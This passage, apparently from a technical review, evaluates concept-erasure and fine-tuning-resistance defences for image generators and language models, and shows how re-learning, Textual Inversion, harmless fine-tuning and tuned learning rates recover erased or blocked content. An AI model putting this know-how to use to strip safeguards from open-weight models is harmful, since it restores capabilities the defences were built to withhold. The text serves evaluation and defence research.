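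The best-matched comparison in the table is between IMMA's two attacks that use LoRA. The gap for DreamBooth LoRA was 27.7%, higher than for re-learned styles and lower than for re-learned objects. Even the larger of these differences, 14 percentage points between objects and personal subjects, could be due to the choice of concepts. Gaps for single concepts range from 12% to 69% for objects and from 1% to 48% for subjects, so with ten concepts in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −5 to +33 points.

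The starting scores cause a further problem that more concepts would not fix. Take two invented cases in which the control reaches a DINO score of 0.70:

- In the re-learning case, the starting score is 0.30 and the immunised model ends at 0.50. The SGR is 29%.
- In the personalisation case, the starting score is 0.50, because a generic lighthouse already looks a bit like the one in the photographs. The immunised model ends at 0.60, and the SGR is 14%.

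The defence stopped exactly half of the rise in both cases. It looks twice as good against re-learning because the rise there was twice as large. MIMA's personalisation gaps may be smaller for a similar reason.

### What erasure leaves in the weights

A more basic difference than the set-up is that re-learning can use any knowledge of the concept that remains in the weights after erasure, while personalisation has to take the subject's details from the photographs. If much of that knowledge remains, re-learning may need only a small change to the weights. In that case, blocking re-learning is a different test of a defence from stopping the model from learning something new.

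*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways erasure might work. The edited model may still be able to draw the concept but steer away from it when the prompt names it. Or the edit may destroy the knowledge, so that the model is unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input. We can't tell the two apart with a normal prompt, because the model draws something else either way.

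They therefore probe the erased model in other ways, including with Textual Inversion. This method can find only pictures that the network can already make, which makes it a weak attack but also makes it useful here.

Two further probes need no training. In one, the original model starts a picture and the erased model finishes it. In the other, the tester adds random noise at every denoising step, so that generation can deviate from the trajectory set by the erasure, and keeps the picture that best matches the erased concept.

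Lu and colleagues ran these tests on ten objects and three artistic styles, using seven erasure methods. Nine of the ten objects also appear in IMMA's re-learning trial. The table shows the percentage of pictures that a classifier recognised as the erased concept. The last column shows accuracy on unrelated concepts. In the picture-finishing test, the original model ran the first 5 of the 50 steps and the erased model ran the rest.

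| Erasure method | Concept's name as prompt | Textual Inversion | Finishing a started picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
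| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

The last three methods are more drastic. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the model against them. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model on the concept and then shifts the original weights in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the concept. All three left much less of the concept to find, but did the most damage to unrelated concepts.

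Textual Inversion recovered the most from UCE and ESD-x. With a new word in place of the name, the UCE models generated the supposedly erased concepts in 71% of pictures, close to the original model's 78% in the picture-finishing test. The LoRA attack in MIMA's re-learning trial started from UCE models, so it may have done little more than reconnect names to concepts the models could still generate.

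No single probe is enough. The extra-noise probe recovered a church in cases where Textual Inversion failed. The task-vector models resisted Textual Inversion, but when Lu and colleagues masked part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, the model filled in a recognisable version. Some probes also help the model. A picture started by the original model may already contain the outline of a church, so finishing it takes less knowledge than drawing a church from nothing.

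Even the starting score depends on the sampler used to generate pictures. ESD and UCE models drew the erased concept close to 0% of the time with a sampler that adds no randomness during denoising, but 13% to 20% of the time with a standard random sampler. A comparison between attacks therefore has to use the same sampler throughout.

Other work also suggests that knowledge survives erasure. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) works backwards from a picture of an erased concept to the starting noise that would produce it, and finds that such pictures remain likely under the erased model. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* traces much of the apparent success of unlearning to a mismatch between a network's last-layer features and the classifier that uses them, while the hidden features remain. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a review of earlier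 attacks that erasure often suppresses concepts without removing them.

But a successful re-learning attack does not by itself show that the model retained anything of the erased concept. *Opt-In Art* (2024) trained an image generator on photographs alone, then used LoRA to teach it an artist's style from a small sample. In user studies and automatic evaluations, the resulting model was on par with models trained on huge collections that included art. If a model trained without paintings can learn a style this way, an erased model can too, and the attack on Monet's style may be partly a personalisation attack.

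A personalisation attack can also amount to re-learning. A film star's face probably appears many times in the training data, so an attacker who "personalises" a model to that face may only be restoring what the model had already learned. Whether the model had learned the concept before the attack matters more than what the attack is called.

### Concepts that return after harmless training

If an attacker trains a model on pictures of other things and an erased concept comes back, the model cannot have learned the concept from those pictures. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens by erasing concepts from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuning it on harmless pictures from the same domain. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they trained the model on other celebrities and checked whether the erased ones came back.

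Erased concepts returned in models treated with ESD. Recognition of the erased celebrities rose from 14% to 95%, and accuracy on three erased objects rose from 19% to 99%. MACE, which combines a direct edit of the weights with fine-tuning, kept objects erased, but recognition of erased celebrities rose from 4% to 39%. In a smaller test with ten erased celebrities, some returned after only 20 training steps. Sometimes an erased concept appeared when the prompt had not asked for it. For example, a prompt for an aeroplane produced a car.

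UCE hardly changed. Accuracy on the erased objects rose from 2.3% to 3.0%, and recognition of celebrities from 0.1% to 0.4%. This seems to contradict Lu and colleagues, who found that UCE left more of the erased knowledge behind than any other method they tested, but the two experiments probably measure different things. UCE redirects one name to a harmless substitute, and training on other names doesn't push the model to undo that. The knowledge stays in the network without a word that leads to it, and Textual Inversion supplies a new word. A model can therefore pass a test with harmless pictures and still be vulnerable to a deliberate attack. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025), which uses light fine-tuning as a diagnostic, found that erased objects came back in both UCE and ESD models.

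In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) took more care to keep the target out of the harmless pictures. For a golf ball, they chose ten related concepts, from golf clubs and tennis balls to yoga mats and piano keyboards. They generated 50 pictures of each, told the generator to leave golf balls out, and used a classifier to discard any picture that still contained one. They then trained the erased model on the concepts one after another. With ESD-u, accuracy on golf balls rose from 0% to 54%. With UCE it rose from 1% to 11%, and with Receler, which inserts small trained adapters, from 0% to 4%.

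A concept counts as revived once the classifier's accuracy reaches 30% and the CLIP score is within 0.02 of the original model's. This yes-or-no verdict can hide large changes, so the scores before and after training are more informative. After the harmless training, the nudity classifier's accuracy had risen from 0% to 61% for Receler and from 16% to 70% for MACE, but nudity doesn't count as revived in either model because the CLIP scores stayed too low.

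Why would pictures of yoga mats bring back a golf ball? Suriyakumar and colleagues propose an explanation based on a simplified model, in which the network predicts noise by multiplying the noised image $x_t$ by a matrix $W$. Erasure leaves $W$ with no output in the directions that belong to the concept. If $P_{\mathcal C}$ is the projection onto those directions, this means $P_{\mathcal C}W=0$. They argue that the concept returns when the gradients of the harmless training overlap with the erased directions. Writing out the gradient of the squared error in this model gives

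$$P_{\mathcal C}\nabla_W L_t=2P_{\mathcal C}\left(W\Sigma_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,I\right)=-2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_{\mathcal C}$$

where $\Sigma_t=\mathbb E[x_tx_t^\top]$ describes the noised training images and $1-\alpha_t$ is the share of noise in them. The term that depends on the images vanishes. At the start of training, the pull back into the erased directions is therefore equally strong whatever the pictures show, because there is noise to predict in every direction. The simplified model makes revival unsurprising, but it doesn't show that overlap is the cause, and it cannot explain why UCE and ESD behave so differently.

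Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, try to stop such revival with about six minutes of extra training after the erasure. When the erased concept is a golf ball, they pick similar-looking things, such as pearls, marbles and eggs, and record the main directions of activity these produce in each layer. They then train the erased model for 100 more steps, removing those directions from every update.

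With ESD-u, the defence kept accuracy for Van Gogh's style below the 30% threshold during harmless training, lowering its peak from 71.4% to 28.6%. The paper calls this complete protection, but 28.6% is only just under the threshold. Accuracy started at about 5%, so the style still recovered roughly a third as much as it did without the defence. The golf ball still returned, but at the fourth checkpoint instead of the first. With ESD-x, the defence did not change when the golf ball returned.

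The paper also states that the projection guarantees later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure. This does not follow, because the projection applies only to the defender's own 100 steps. Anyone who fine-tunes the model afterwards uses ordinary updates, which can go in any direction.

George and colleagues' UCE model generated golf balls in 1% of images before any fine-tuning. The UCE model that Aladawi and colleagues prepared generated them in 80%, so there was no erasure to protect. The same method, concept and base model can evidently produce very different starting scores, so a tester has to measure the starting score rather than take it from an earlier paper.

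### Separating recovery from new learning

Language model researchers have a cleaner way to tell whether an attack recovers old knowledge or teaches it anew. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) take a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and apply unlearning, the usual term for erasure in language models, to all of them. They then retrain the model on some of the facts, $T$, and test it on the rest, $V$.

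Knowing the date of one event does not help anyone guess the date of an unrelated one. So if training on $T$ makes the model answer questions about $V$ correctly, the answers must already have been in its weights, and the training only undid the model's general tendency not to output them.

Counting the steps a model takes to re-learn a fact, a common alternative, has no natural baseline. If a model gives the right answer after 50 steps, it is hard to tell whether it remembered the fact or learned it quickly. Immunisation makes this worse, because a defence that slows all training would increase the count even if every fact were still in the weights.

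Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Deeb and Roger split each dataset into five parts of 157 questions, retrained on four and tested on the fifth. They removed the facts using ordinary sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that the unlearning could not succeed merely by blocking one format. Their main measure is

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on }T}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after retraining on }T}$$

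For facts the model had learned in pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods when they did little damage to other abilities, so the methods had hidden most of the knowledge rather than removed it.

The design depends on $T$ containing no information about $V$, which Deeb and Roger checked using invented people with random birth years. A model that had never seen these birth years scored at most 31.2% on $V$ after training on $T$, against 25% for guessing among four answers. Most re-learning trials on image generators lack this control, which shows how much of the final score an attacker could get from a model that never learned the material.

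The recovery rate does not subtract correct guesses, so a low rate can mean that the model recovered nothing. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then removed them, two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a model that had recovered none of them would score about that much by guessing. The third method still had a high rate. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is shallower and easier to remove, so tests that use it may make unlearning look more effective than it is.

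They also tried the attack on RepNoise, an immunisation method for language models that adds noise to the internal representations of harmful text. They searched more extensively over learning rates and training lengths than they did for other methods, and found settings at which the immunised model scored as well on the held-out facts as the original model did after fine-tuning. This suggests that a test with one standard setting could have missed the result.

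A low score on $V$ is weaker evidence than a high one. If a method hides each fact separately, in a different part of the network, exposing some facts need not expose the others. UCE may do this in image generators, because it redirects each name individually. The design also needs independent facts, and Deeb and Roger point out that a skill such as programming does not divide into these.

Artistic styles are also hard to separate, since training on Monet teaches a model something about Renoir. Faces and landmarks would suit this test better. A tester could erase 50 landmarks, retrain the model on 40 of them and check whether it can draw the other ten again. The test set should also include ten landmarks that the original model never knew. If the retrained model starts to draw those correctly, the training pictures contained information about them.

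### A fairer comparison

The following design for comparing the two attacks is a proposal based on the evidence above. It aims to keep everything the same except whether the model could previously generate the subject.

The tester collects matched pairs of subjects, such as a famous lighthouse and an obscure one, with the same number and variety of photographs of each. The tester checks that the base model can draw the famous lighthouse by name and cannot draw the obscure one, even with Textual Inversion, and then uses an erasure method to remove the famous subjects. Both attacks start from the resulting model, one to re-learn the famous subjects and the other to learn the obscure ones for the first time.

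One copy of this model stays as it is and serves as the control. The defender immunises the other against all the subjects, using photographs that the attacker will not have. The attacks on both models then follow the same rules:

- Every subject gets the same adaptation methods, number of photographs and maximum number of steps.
- The attacker uses an invented word for famous and obscure subjects alike. A separate run with the famous subject's real name shows how much the old name helps.
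- Each attack gets the same number of tuning attempts, and the attacker tunes separately on the control and on the immunised model. Settings that work best on one may be poor on the other.
- The tester chooses the best checkpoint with one set of prompts and reports the score on another, so that a lucky batch of pictures does not count as success.

A network that recognises individual subjects would be better than DINO for scoring, since it should give a generic lighthouse a score close to zero. The tester should try it on real photographs first, because it may recognise famous subjects more reliably than obscure ones.

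For each pair $k$, the tester calculates the recovered share for both attacks, subtracting each model's own starting score, and takes the difference:

$$D_k=R_k^{\text{re-learning}}-R_k^{\text{personalisation}}$$

A positive $D_k$ means that the defence was weaker against re-learning than against personalisation. If most differences are clearly positive, knowledge left in the weights is helping the attacker get past the immunisation. If they cluster around zero, the defence seems to obstruct the training itself, whatever the model was trained on before.

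The tester should run each attack several times with different random seeds to show how much the result for one subject varies. The confidence interval for the average should come from the variation between pairs, because even a thousand pictures of one lighthouse provide little evidence about results for bridges. The tester should also decide in advance how far the control's score must rise for a pair to count.

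Here is how the calculation might look for six pairs, using **entirely invented numbers**. Except for the recovered shares and their difference, each number is the percentage of generated pictures in which the recogniser finds the right subject. For simplicity, the control and the immunised model have the same starting score.

| Pair | Re-learning: start | Re-learning: control | Re-learning: immunised | Recovered share (%) | Personalisation: start | Personalisation: control | Personalisation: immunised | Recovered share (%) | Difference (points) |
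|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 2 | 82 | 42 | 50 | 0 | 60 | 18 | 30 | 20 |
| Bridge | 4 | 84 | 28 | 30 | 0 | 50 | 20 | 40 | −10 |
| Church | 0 | 80 | 48 | 60 | 2 | 52 | 12 | 20 | 40 |
| Statue | 2 | 72 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 70 | 21 | 30 | 10 |
| Castle | 5 | 85 | 61 | 70 | 0 | 40 | 16 | 40 | 30 |
| Tower | 0 | 90 | 45 | 50 | 1 | 5 | 1 | – | – |

Personalisation failed on the control for the tower, so this pair must be excluded. Including it would raise the average difference from 18 points to 23.

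In the other five pairs, re-learning recovered an average of 50% of the control's rise and personalisation recovered 32%. The 95% confidence interval for this 18-point difference runs from −6 to +42, so five pairs are too few to tell which attack the defence resists better. With the same variation between pairs, about 17 pairs would be needed to narrow the interval to 10 points either way.

The tester should publish the raw scores along with the differences, because an attacker cares about the pictures, not the ratio. In this example, the defence did better against personalisation, but the immunised model still drew the right church in 12% of pictures. Someone who generated a hundred pictures would have about a dozen of the right church to choose from.

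## What mathematical analysis can and cannot show

An experiment measures how well an immunised model resists the attacks that researchers ran, for as long as they ran them. A mathematical proof could in principle cover every attack of a certain kind. The existing mathematical results are mostly about how many training steps an attack needs. They are exact for simple linear models and much looser for the networks that developers release.

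### The condition number

Gradient descent, the basic method behind all the attacks above, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If the loss forms a round bowl around the best weights, each step heads straight for the bottom. In a long, narrow valley, the steps must be small to avoid overshooting the steep sides, so progress along the nearly flat floor is slow.

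The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes the curvature in every direction. Its condition number $\kappa$ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest:

$$\kappa=\frac{\sigma^{\max}}{\sigma^{\min}}$$

A round bowl has $\kappa=1$, and a narrow valley has a large $\kappa$. When the loss curves upwards in every direction, gradient descent with a suitable fixed step size satisfies

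$$\lVert w_t-w^*\rVert^2\le\left(1-\frac1\kappa\right)^t\lVert w_0-w^*\rVert^2$$

where $w_0$ are the starting weights, $w_t$ the weights after $t$ steps and $w^*$ the best weights. To find out how many steps cut the squared error to 1% of its starting value, set the factor $(1-1/\kappa)^t$ to 0.01 and solve for $t$:

| Condition number | Steps to reach 1% of the squared error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 44 |
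| 100 | 458 |
| 1,000 | 4,603 |

The attack takes roughly $4.6\kappa$ steps, so a defender who makes the condition number $\kappa$ ten times larger can hope to make the attack about ten times longer.

An attack can be fast even when the condition number is large, because the convergence bound is only an upper limit on the error. Suppose that the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.001 in the other, giving a condition number of 1,000, and that both weights start at a distance of 1 from their best values. With a step size of 1, a single step removes all the error in the steep direction and lowers the loss by 99.9%, though about half of the squared distance to the best weights remains. A large condition number slows an attacker only if the harmful task depends on the flat directions.

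### An immunised linear model

Zheng and colleagues use the condition number to define immunisation for a model with two parts. A feature extractor turns each input into a list of features, and a classifier makes a prediction from them. The attacker uses linear probing, which means freezing the extractor and training only a new linear classifier on top of it. The extractor is linear too, and simply multiplies the input by a square matrix $\theta$. With squared error as the loss, the attacker solves

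$$\min_w\lVert X_{\text H}\,\theta w-Y\rVert^2$$

where the rows of $X_{\text H}$ are the harmful inputs and $Y$ contains the desired outputs. Apart from a constant factor, the Hessian is $\theta^\top K_{\text H}\theta$, with $K_{\text H}=X_{\text H}^\top X_{\text H}$. The matrix $K_{\text H}$ records how much the inputs vary in each direction, and the extractor stretches or squeezes that variation.

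Their definition has three parts:

1. The harmful task has a much larger condition number with the immunised extractor than with the raw inputs.
2. The harmless task has a condition number no larger than with the raw inputs.
3. The model still performs the harmless task about as well as before.

The first two parts can conflict because both tasks share one extractor. Whether it can satisfy both depends partly on the angles between the main directions of variation in the harmful and the harmless data. Suppose the harmless data have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the harmful data have the reverse. Both condition numbers are 100. An extractor that shrinks the first axis to a tenth of its length gives the harmless data equal variance along both axes, which lowers their condition number to 1, and raises the harmful condition number to 10,000. If the two sets of data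 vary in exactly the same way, every extractor gives them the same condition number, so immunisation is impossible.

Zheng and colleagues express this through the angles alone, but the amounts of variation matter as well. (Their formula for the Hessian's singular values is exact only when the extractor stretches the data along the data's own main directions.) A more general limit follows from comparing the curvature of the two tasks in each direction. With $K_{\text P}$ for the harmless data,

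$$\frac{\kappa(\theta^\top K_{\text H}\theta)}{\kappa(\theta^\top K_{\text P}\theta)}\le\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $K_{\text P}^{-1}K_{\text H}$. No linear extractor can exceed this ratio, and it is close to 1 when the two kinds of data are alike. This is the linear version of a problem that the personalisation trials avoided, namely blocking one plush tortoise while leaving the model able to learn another.

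The Hessian is also computed from the harmful inputs but not the outputs $Y$. An extractor immunised in this sense therefore has the same condition number for every task that uses those inputs, harmful or not, so the condition number cannot show whether the harmful task depends on the flat directions.

### Why the attacker still gets there

The best classifier on an immunised linear model is exactly as good as the best one on the raw inputs, provided that $\theta$ is invertible. To see this, write $v=\theta w$. Every $v$ then comes from exactly one $w$, namely $\theta^{-1}v$, so searching over all $w$ is the same as searching over all $v$:

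$$\min_w\lVert X_{\text H}\,\theta w-Y\rVert^2=\min_v\lVert X_{\text H}\,v-Y\rVert^2$$

The right-hand side does not contain $\theta$. If $v^*$ is the best solution for the raw inputs, the attacker's best classifier is $w^*=\theta^{-1}v^*$, and its predictions are identical to those of $v^*$ on the raw inputs, because $X_{\text H}\theta w^*=X_{\text H}v^*$. This kind of immunisation therefore makes the attacker's training take longer to reach the best classifier without changing that classifier's predictions.

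Zheng and colleagues point out that an invertible extractor loses nothing on the harmless task, so a linear model can satisfy the third part of their definition exactly. For the same reason, the extractor does not worsen the result an attacker can reach. A matrix that removed some directions completely would not be invertible, and no classifier on top of it could recover them. But harmless tasks would lose those directions too, and an attacker who retrained the extractor would not be limited by their removal.

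Even the delay applies only to attackers who use gradient descent. Ordinary statistics software can solve a least-squares problem with a few dozen features exactly and almost instantly.

### The relative immunisation ratio

To score a defence, Zheng and colleagues divide the change in the harmful task's condition number by the change in the harmless task's. With $H_{\text H}$ and $H_{\text P}$ for the two Hessians, $\theta_{\text I}$ for the immunised extractor and $I$ for the identity matrix, which leaves the inputs as they are, the relative immunisation ratio is

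$$\text{RIR}=\frac{\kappa(H_{\text H}(\theta_{\text I}))}{\kappa(H_{\text H}(I))}\Bigg/\frac{\kappa(H_{\text P}(\theta_{\text I}))}{\kappa(H_{\text P}(I))}$$

A good defence should have an RIR far above 1. The proposed method trains the extractor on the harmless task with two extra penalty terms, one that raises the condition number for the harmful task and one that lowers it for the harmless task. A small enough step on either term alone provably moves its condition number in the intended direction, but the proof does not cover the combined updates that the method makes.

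They compared it with three alternatives: the harmful penalty alone, a version of IMMA adapted to this setting, and direct optimisation of the difference between the two condition numbers. In the house-price test, each house had 79 features. The harmless task was predicting plot size, and predicting the sale price stood in for the harmful one. The second test involved recognising handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Each of the 90 ordered pairs of digits supplied one harmful and one harmless task.

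| Test | Method | Harmful condition number multiplied by | Harmless condition number multiplied by | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | Both penalties | 18.9 | 0.053 | 356.2 |
| House prices | Direct optimisation | 1.5 | 0.016 | 92.6 |
| House prices | IMMA | 7.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| House prices | Harmful penalty alone | 90.0 | 72.4 | 1.2 |
| Digits | Both penalties | 6.3 | 0.15 | 70.0 |
| Digits | Direct optimisation | 3.2 | 0.76 | 69.7 |
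| Digits | IMMA | 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Digits | Harmful penalty alone | 14.8 | 8.7 | 1.9 |

Direct optimisation on house prices shows how a high RIR can mislead. It scored 92.6, but the harmful task became only 1.5 times worse conditioned, so by the bound an attack would need about 50% more steps. Nearly all of the score comes from the harmless task becoming about 60 times better conditioned, which helps honest users but does nothing to stop an attacker. The harmful penalty alone slowed the attack most, by a factor of about 90, but it has the lowest RIR in the test because it slowed the harmless task almost as much.

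The best score, an RIR of 356, combines a harmful task that became about 19 times harder with a harmless task that became about 19 times easier. The attack therefore takes about 19 times as long, not 356 times.

Averaging also distorts the results of the digit test. Direct optimisation failed on 32 of the 90 pairs, while the full method succeeded on all of them, yet direct optimisation's average RIR of about 70 seems to match the full method's. A few very large ratios can inflate the average. Taking the ratio of the two average changes instead gives about 4 for direct optimisation and 43 for the full method.

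RIR measures how well a method controls condition numbers, and by that measure IMMA succeeded on only one pair of digits. But its developers designed it for a different purpose, which was to keep the loss high after a short simulated attack.

### From linear models to ImageNet networks

Zheng and colleagues then applied the method to two image classifiers trained on ImageNet: ResNet18, a small convolutional network, and a vision transformer (ViT). Recognising car models (from the Stanford Cars dataset) and guessing the country where a photograph was taken (from Country211) stood in for harmful tasks. Here they compared each immunised network with the same network before immunisation.

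| Network | Harmful task | Harmful condition number multiplied by | RIR | ImageNet accuracy before (%) | ImageNet accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Cars | 2.4 | 3.5 | 68.2 | 62.4 |
| ResNet18 | Country211 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 68.2 | 65.0 |
| ViT | Cars | 7.9 | 34.5 | 81.8 | 82.8 |
| ViT | Country211 | 20.9 | 41.3 | 81.8 | 83.2 |

On ResNet18, the method lowered ImageNet accuracy by about six points and made the car task 2.4 times worse conditioned. If the bound is a fair guide, an attack that took an hour would now take about two and a half hours. The ViT results were better on both measures, and accuracy rose slightly, probably because immunisation included some further training on ImageNet.

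The condition numbers are rough estimates from groups of 100 images. The networks produce 512 or 768 features, but 100 images can reveal variation in at most 100 directions, so the estimates may miss the directions with the least variation. Linear probing is more convincing because it tests learning directly. When Zheng and colleagues ran it on the car images, the networks immunised with their method learned more slowly than those from the other methods.

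Linear probing is a narrow attack, though. The attacker has access to every weight in the model but trains only one layer and keeps the feature extractor frozen. Among attacks on image generators, Textual Inversion is the most similar to linear probing. This analysis does not bound how fast an attack like DreamBooth can retrain the whole network.

### Slowing the whole network

Deep networks have directions in which the loss is flat or curves downwards, so the bound based on the condition number no longer applies. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, work with the largest curvature instead. They write $L$ for an upper limit on the curvature anywhere. Gradient descent needs a step size of about $1/L$, and with steps much larger than that it overshoots and diverges. The number of steps that is enough to bring the gradient down to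 size $\epsilon$ is

$$k=\frac{L^2\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $\theta_0$ are the released weights and $\theta_*$ the weights at which training settles. Nesterov's accelerated method, which carries momentum from one step to the next, does better on bowl-shaped losses, where the number grows only with $\sqrt L$. Making $L$ a hundred times larger multiplies the figure for plain gradient descent by 10,000 and Nesterov's by 10. As with the condition number, these are step counts that suffice, and a particular attack may need fewer.

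The formula leaves a defender few options. Moving the released weights far from any harmful solution is difficult because pre-trained weights are already close to good solutions for many tasks. Trapping the attacker in a bad local minimum is also difficult because such minima are rare in deep networks, hard to find and possible to escape. The remaining option is to raise the curvature. Rosati and colleagues prove that the largest curvature of a network is at least $g\,\sigma_1(B)$, where $B$ is one of the weight matrices and $\sigma_1(B)$, its largest singular value, is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. The factor $g$ depends on the parts of the Hessian on either side of $B$ and on how well they align with $B$. Unless these parts are badly misaligned with $B$, a defender can raise the curvature as far as desired by increasing one singular value.

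SpecDef multiplies the singular values in a few layers and cancels the effect elsewhere, so that the model's outputs stay the same. Even when it multiplied them by a billion, scores on standard language benchmarks changed by no more than a point. Computers store weights with limited precision, so below a certain learning rate an attacker's updates are too small to have any effect. With enough curvature, every learning rate is either too small to teach the model anything or large enough to make training diverge.

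Rosati and colleagues also ran a nudity trial like IMMA's, but included a score from before the attack. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 346 detections of exposed body parts, and ESD reduced them to 59. After an attack with LoRA, the unprotected erased model produced 311, the IMMA model 128 and the SpecDef model none. IMMA's recovered share is (128 − 59)/(311 − 59), or about 27%. SpecDef's zero is lower than the erased model's score before the attack, which suggests that training wrecked the image generator. Rosati and colleagues count such a collapse as a successful defence.

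SpecDef blocks training on all data, so the model also collapses in the same way when an innocent user tries to train it. It meets the stability condition almost perfectly but fails the trainability condition, so it would suit a finished chatbot better than an image generator that people download to personalise.

Increasing curvature can sometimes speed up training. Fine-tuning an unmodified Llama model on harmful answers at the lowest learning rate took 293 steps on average to reach the target score for harmfulness. With the SpecDef defence applied at a multiplier of 1,000, it took 33, although the model's general language ability had deteriorated badly in at least one of the three runs. Rosati and colleagues explain that higher curvature also makes the gradients larger, which speeds up common optimisers as long as training does not diverge. A defence at partial strength can therefore help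 the attacker. At full strength, SpecDef held up against three optimisers designed to account for curvature.

A defence may also fail to slow the learning of a particular task. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) presents another way of making weights hard to fine-tune and tests it on tasks that include judging whether a text is positive or negative. On this simple task, locked models with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters reached 90% accuracy after 191, 29 and 164 steps, compared with 185, 29 and 174 for ordinary models.

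### Where the protection ends

Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who understands their defence can restore fast training, though doing so makes the model larger. The added size grows only with the logarithm of the defender's multiplier, so raising the multiplier from a thousand to a million roughly doubles it. When they tried this on a small language model, undoing the strongest setting increased the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

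The limit also applies to methods other than SpecDef. Under fairly standard assumptions about the network and its data, the paper shows that the only way to raise the curvature without bound while keeping the outputs unchanged is to alter the weight matrices, and that an attacker can reverse any such change in the same kind of way. It concludes that slowing convergence can prevent accidents, such as a user unintentionally removing a safeguard, but cannot protect against a capable attacker.

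This proof only partly covers IMMA and *GIFT* because they also change what the model outputs. *GIFT* in particular is meant to destroy information about the target, but Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model that has no information about a concept will not necessarily learn it slowly.

They define resistance as the number of updates that an attack needs to bring the loss on the harmful task below a chosen threshold. A guarantee may cover one specified attack or a whole family $\mathfrak A$ of attacks, in which case it can promise no more than the fastest member allows:

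$$\tau_{\mathfrak A}(\theta)=\inf_{\mathcal A\in\mathfrak A}\tau(\theta;\mathcal A)$$

Here $\tau(\theta;\mathcal A)$ is the number of updates that attack $\mathcal A$ needs on the released weights $\theta$.

A model whose last layer has all its weights set to zero gives the same output for every input, so its output contains no information about the right answer. If the features below that layer are useful and perfectly conditioned, with $\kappa=1$, the bound at the start of this section gives an error of zero after one step. The paper constructs such a model, which has no information about the harmful task by either of two standard measures and still recovers in one update.

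Two models with identical outputs can also train at different speeds, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. The paper demonstrates this with a pair of language models whose developers had filtered dangerous biology out of the training data for only one. The filtered model took a median of 150 updates to reach 60% accuracy on the attacker's training questions, and the unfiltered one took 125. A version of the unfiltered model with different weights but the same outputs took 225, although it still contained all the dangerous knowledge.

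The paper argues that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own. Three runs per model and 293 updates are limited evidence for such a strong conclusion, but the example does support Deeb and Roger's objection to counting the steps a model takes to re-learn something.

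## What happens when the attack is repeated, varied or prolonged

When an immunised model survives an attack, either the defence is good or the attack was poor. Running the same attack on a control model only partly shows which. It identifies attacks that fail on both models, as DreamBooth did on the chair and the lighthouse. But an attack can work on the control and fail on the immunised model for a trivial reason, such as the two needing different learning rates (the learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step). An attacker who tried a second learning rate might then succeed.

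Researchers ran into the same problem earlier with adversarial examples, inputs changed slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Many published defences against them failed once other researchers attacked with more effort. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommended ways to address this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). One, as recounted in *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), is to plot the attack's success against its number of iterations and check that doubling the iterations does not increase it. Few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

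For an immunised model, iterations are training steps, so the tester should keep lengthening the attack until more steps no longer recover more of the target concept. A flat curve can still mislead, because recovery may start late. In the style trial, the *GIFT* model produced only noise until about step 600 and then began to reproduce its training pictures. A tester who doubled the attack from 100 steps to 200 and then 400 would have seen no change and stopped too early. More steps also won't fix an attack that goes wrong at the start, as happened in some of the best-known tests on language models.

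### Repeating the attacks on RepNoise and TAR

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-tested two defences, using the models released by the defences' developers. One was RepNoise, which is meant to stop people from fine-tuning a chat model to answer harmful questions. Its developers had reported that the protected model still refused more than 90% of such questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

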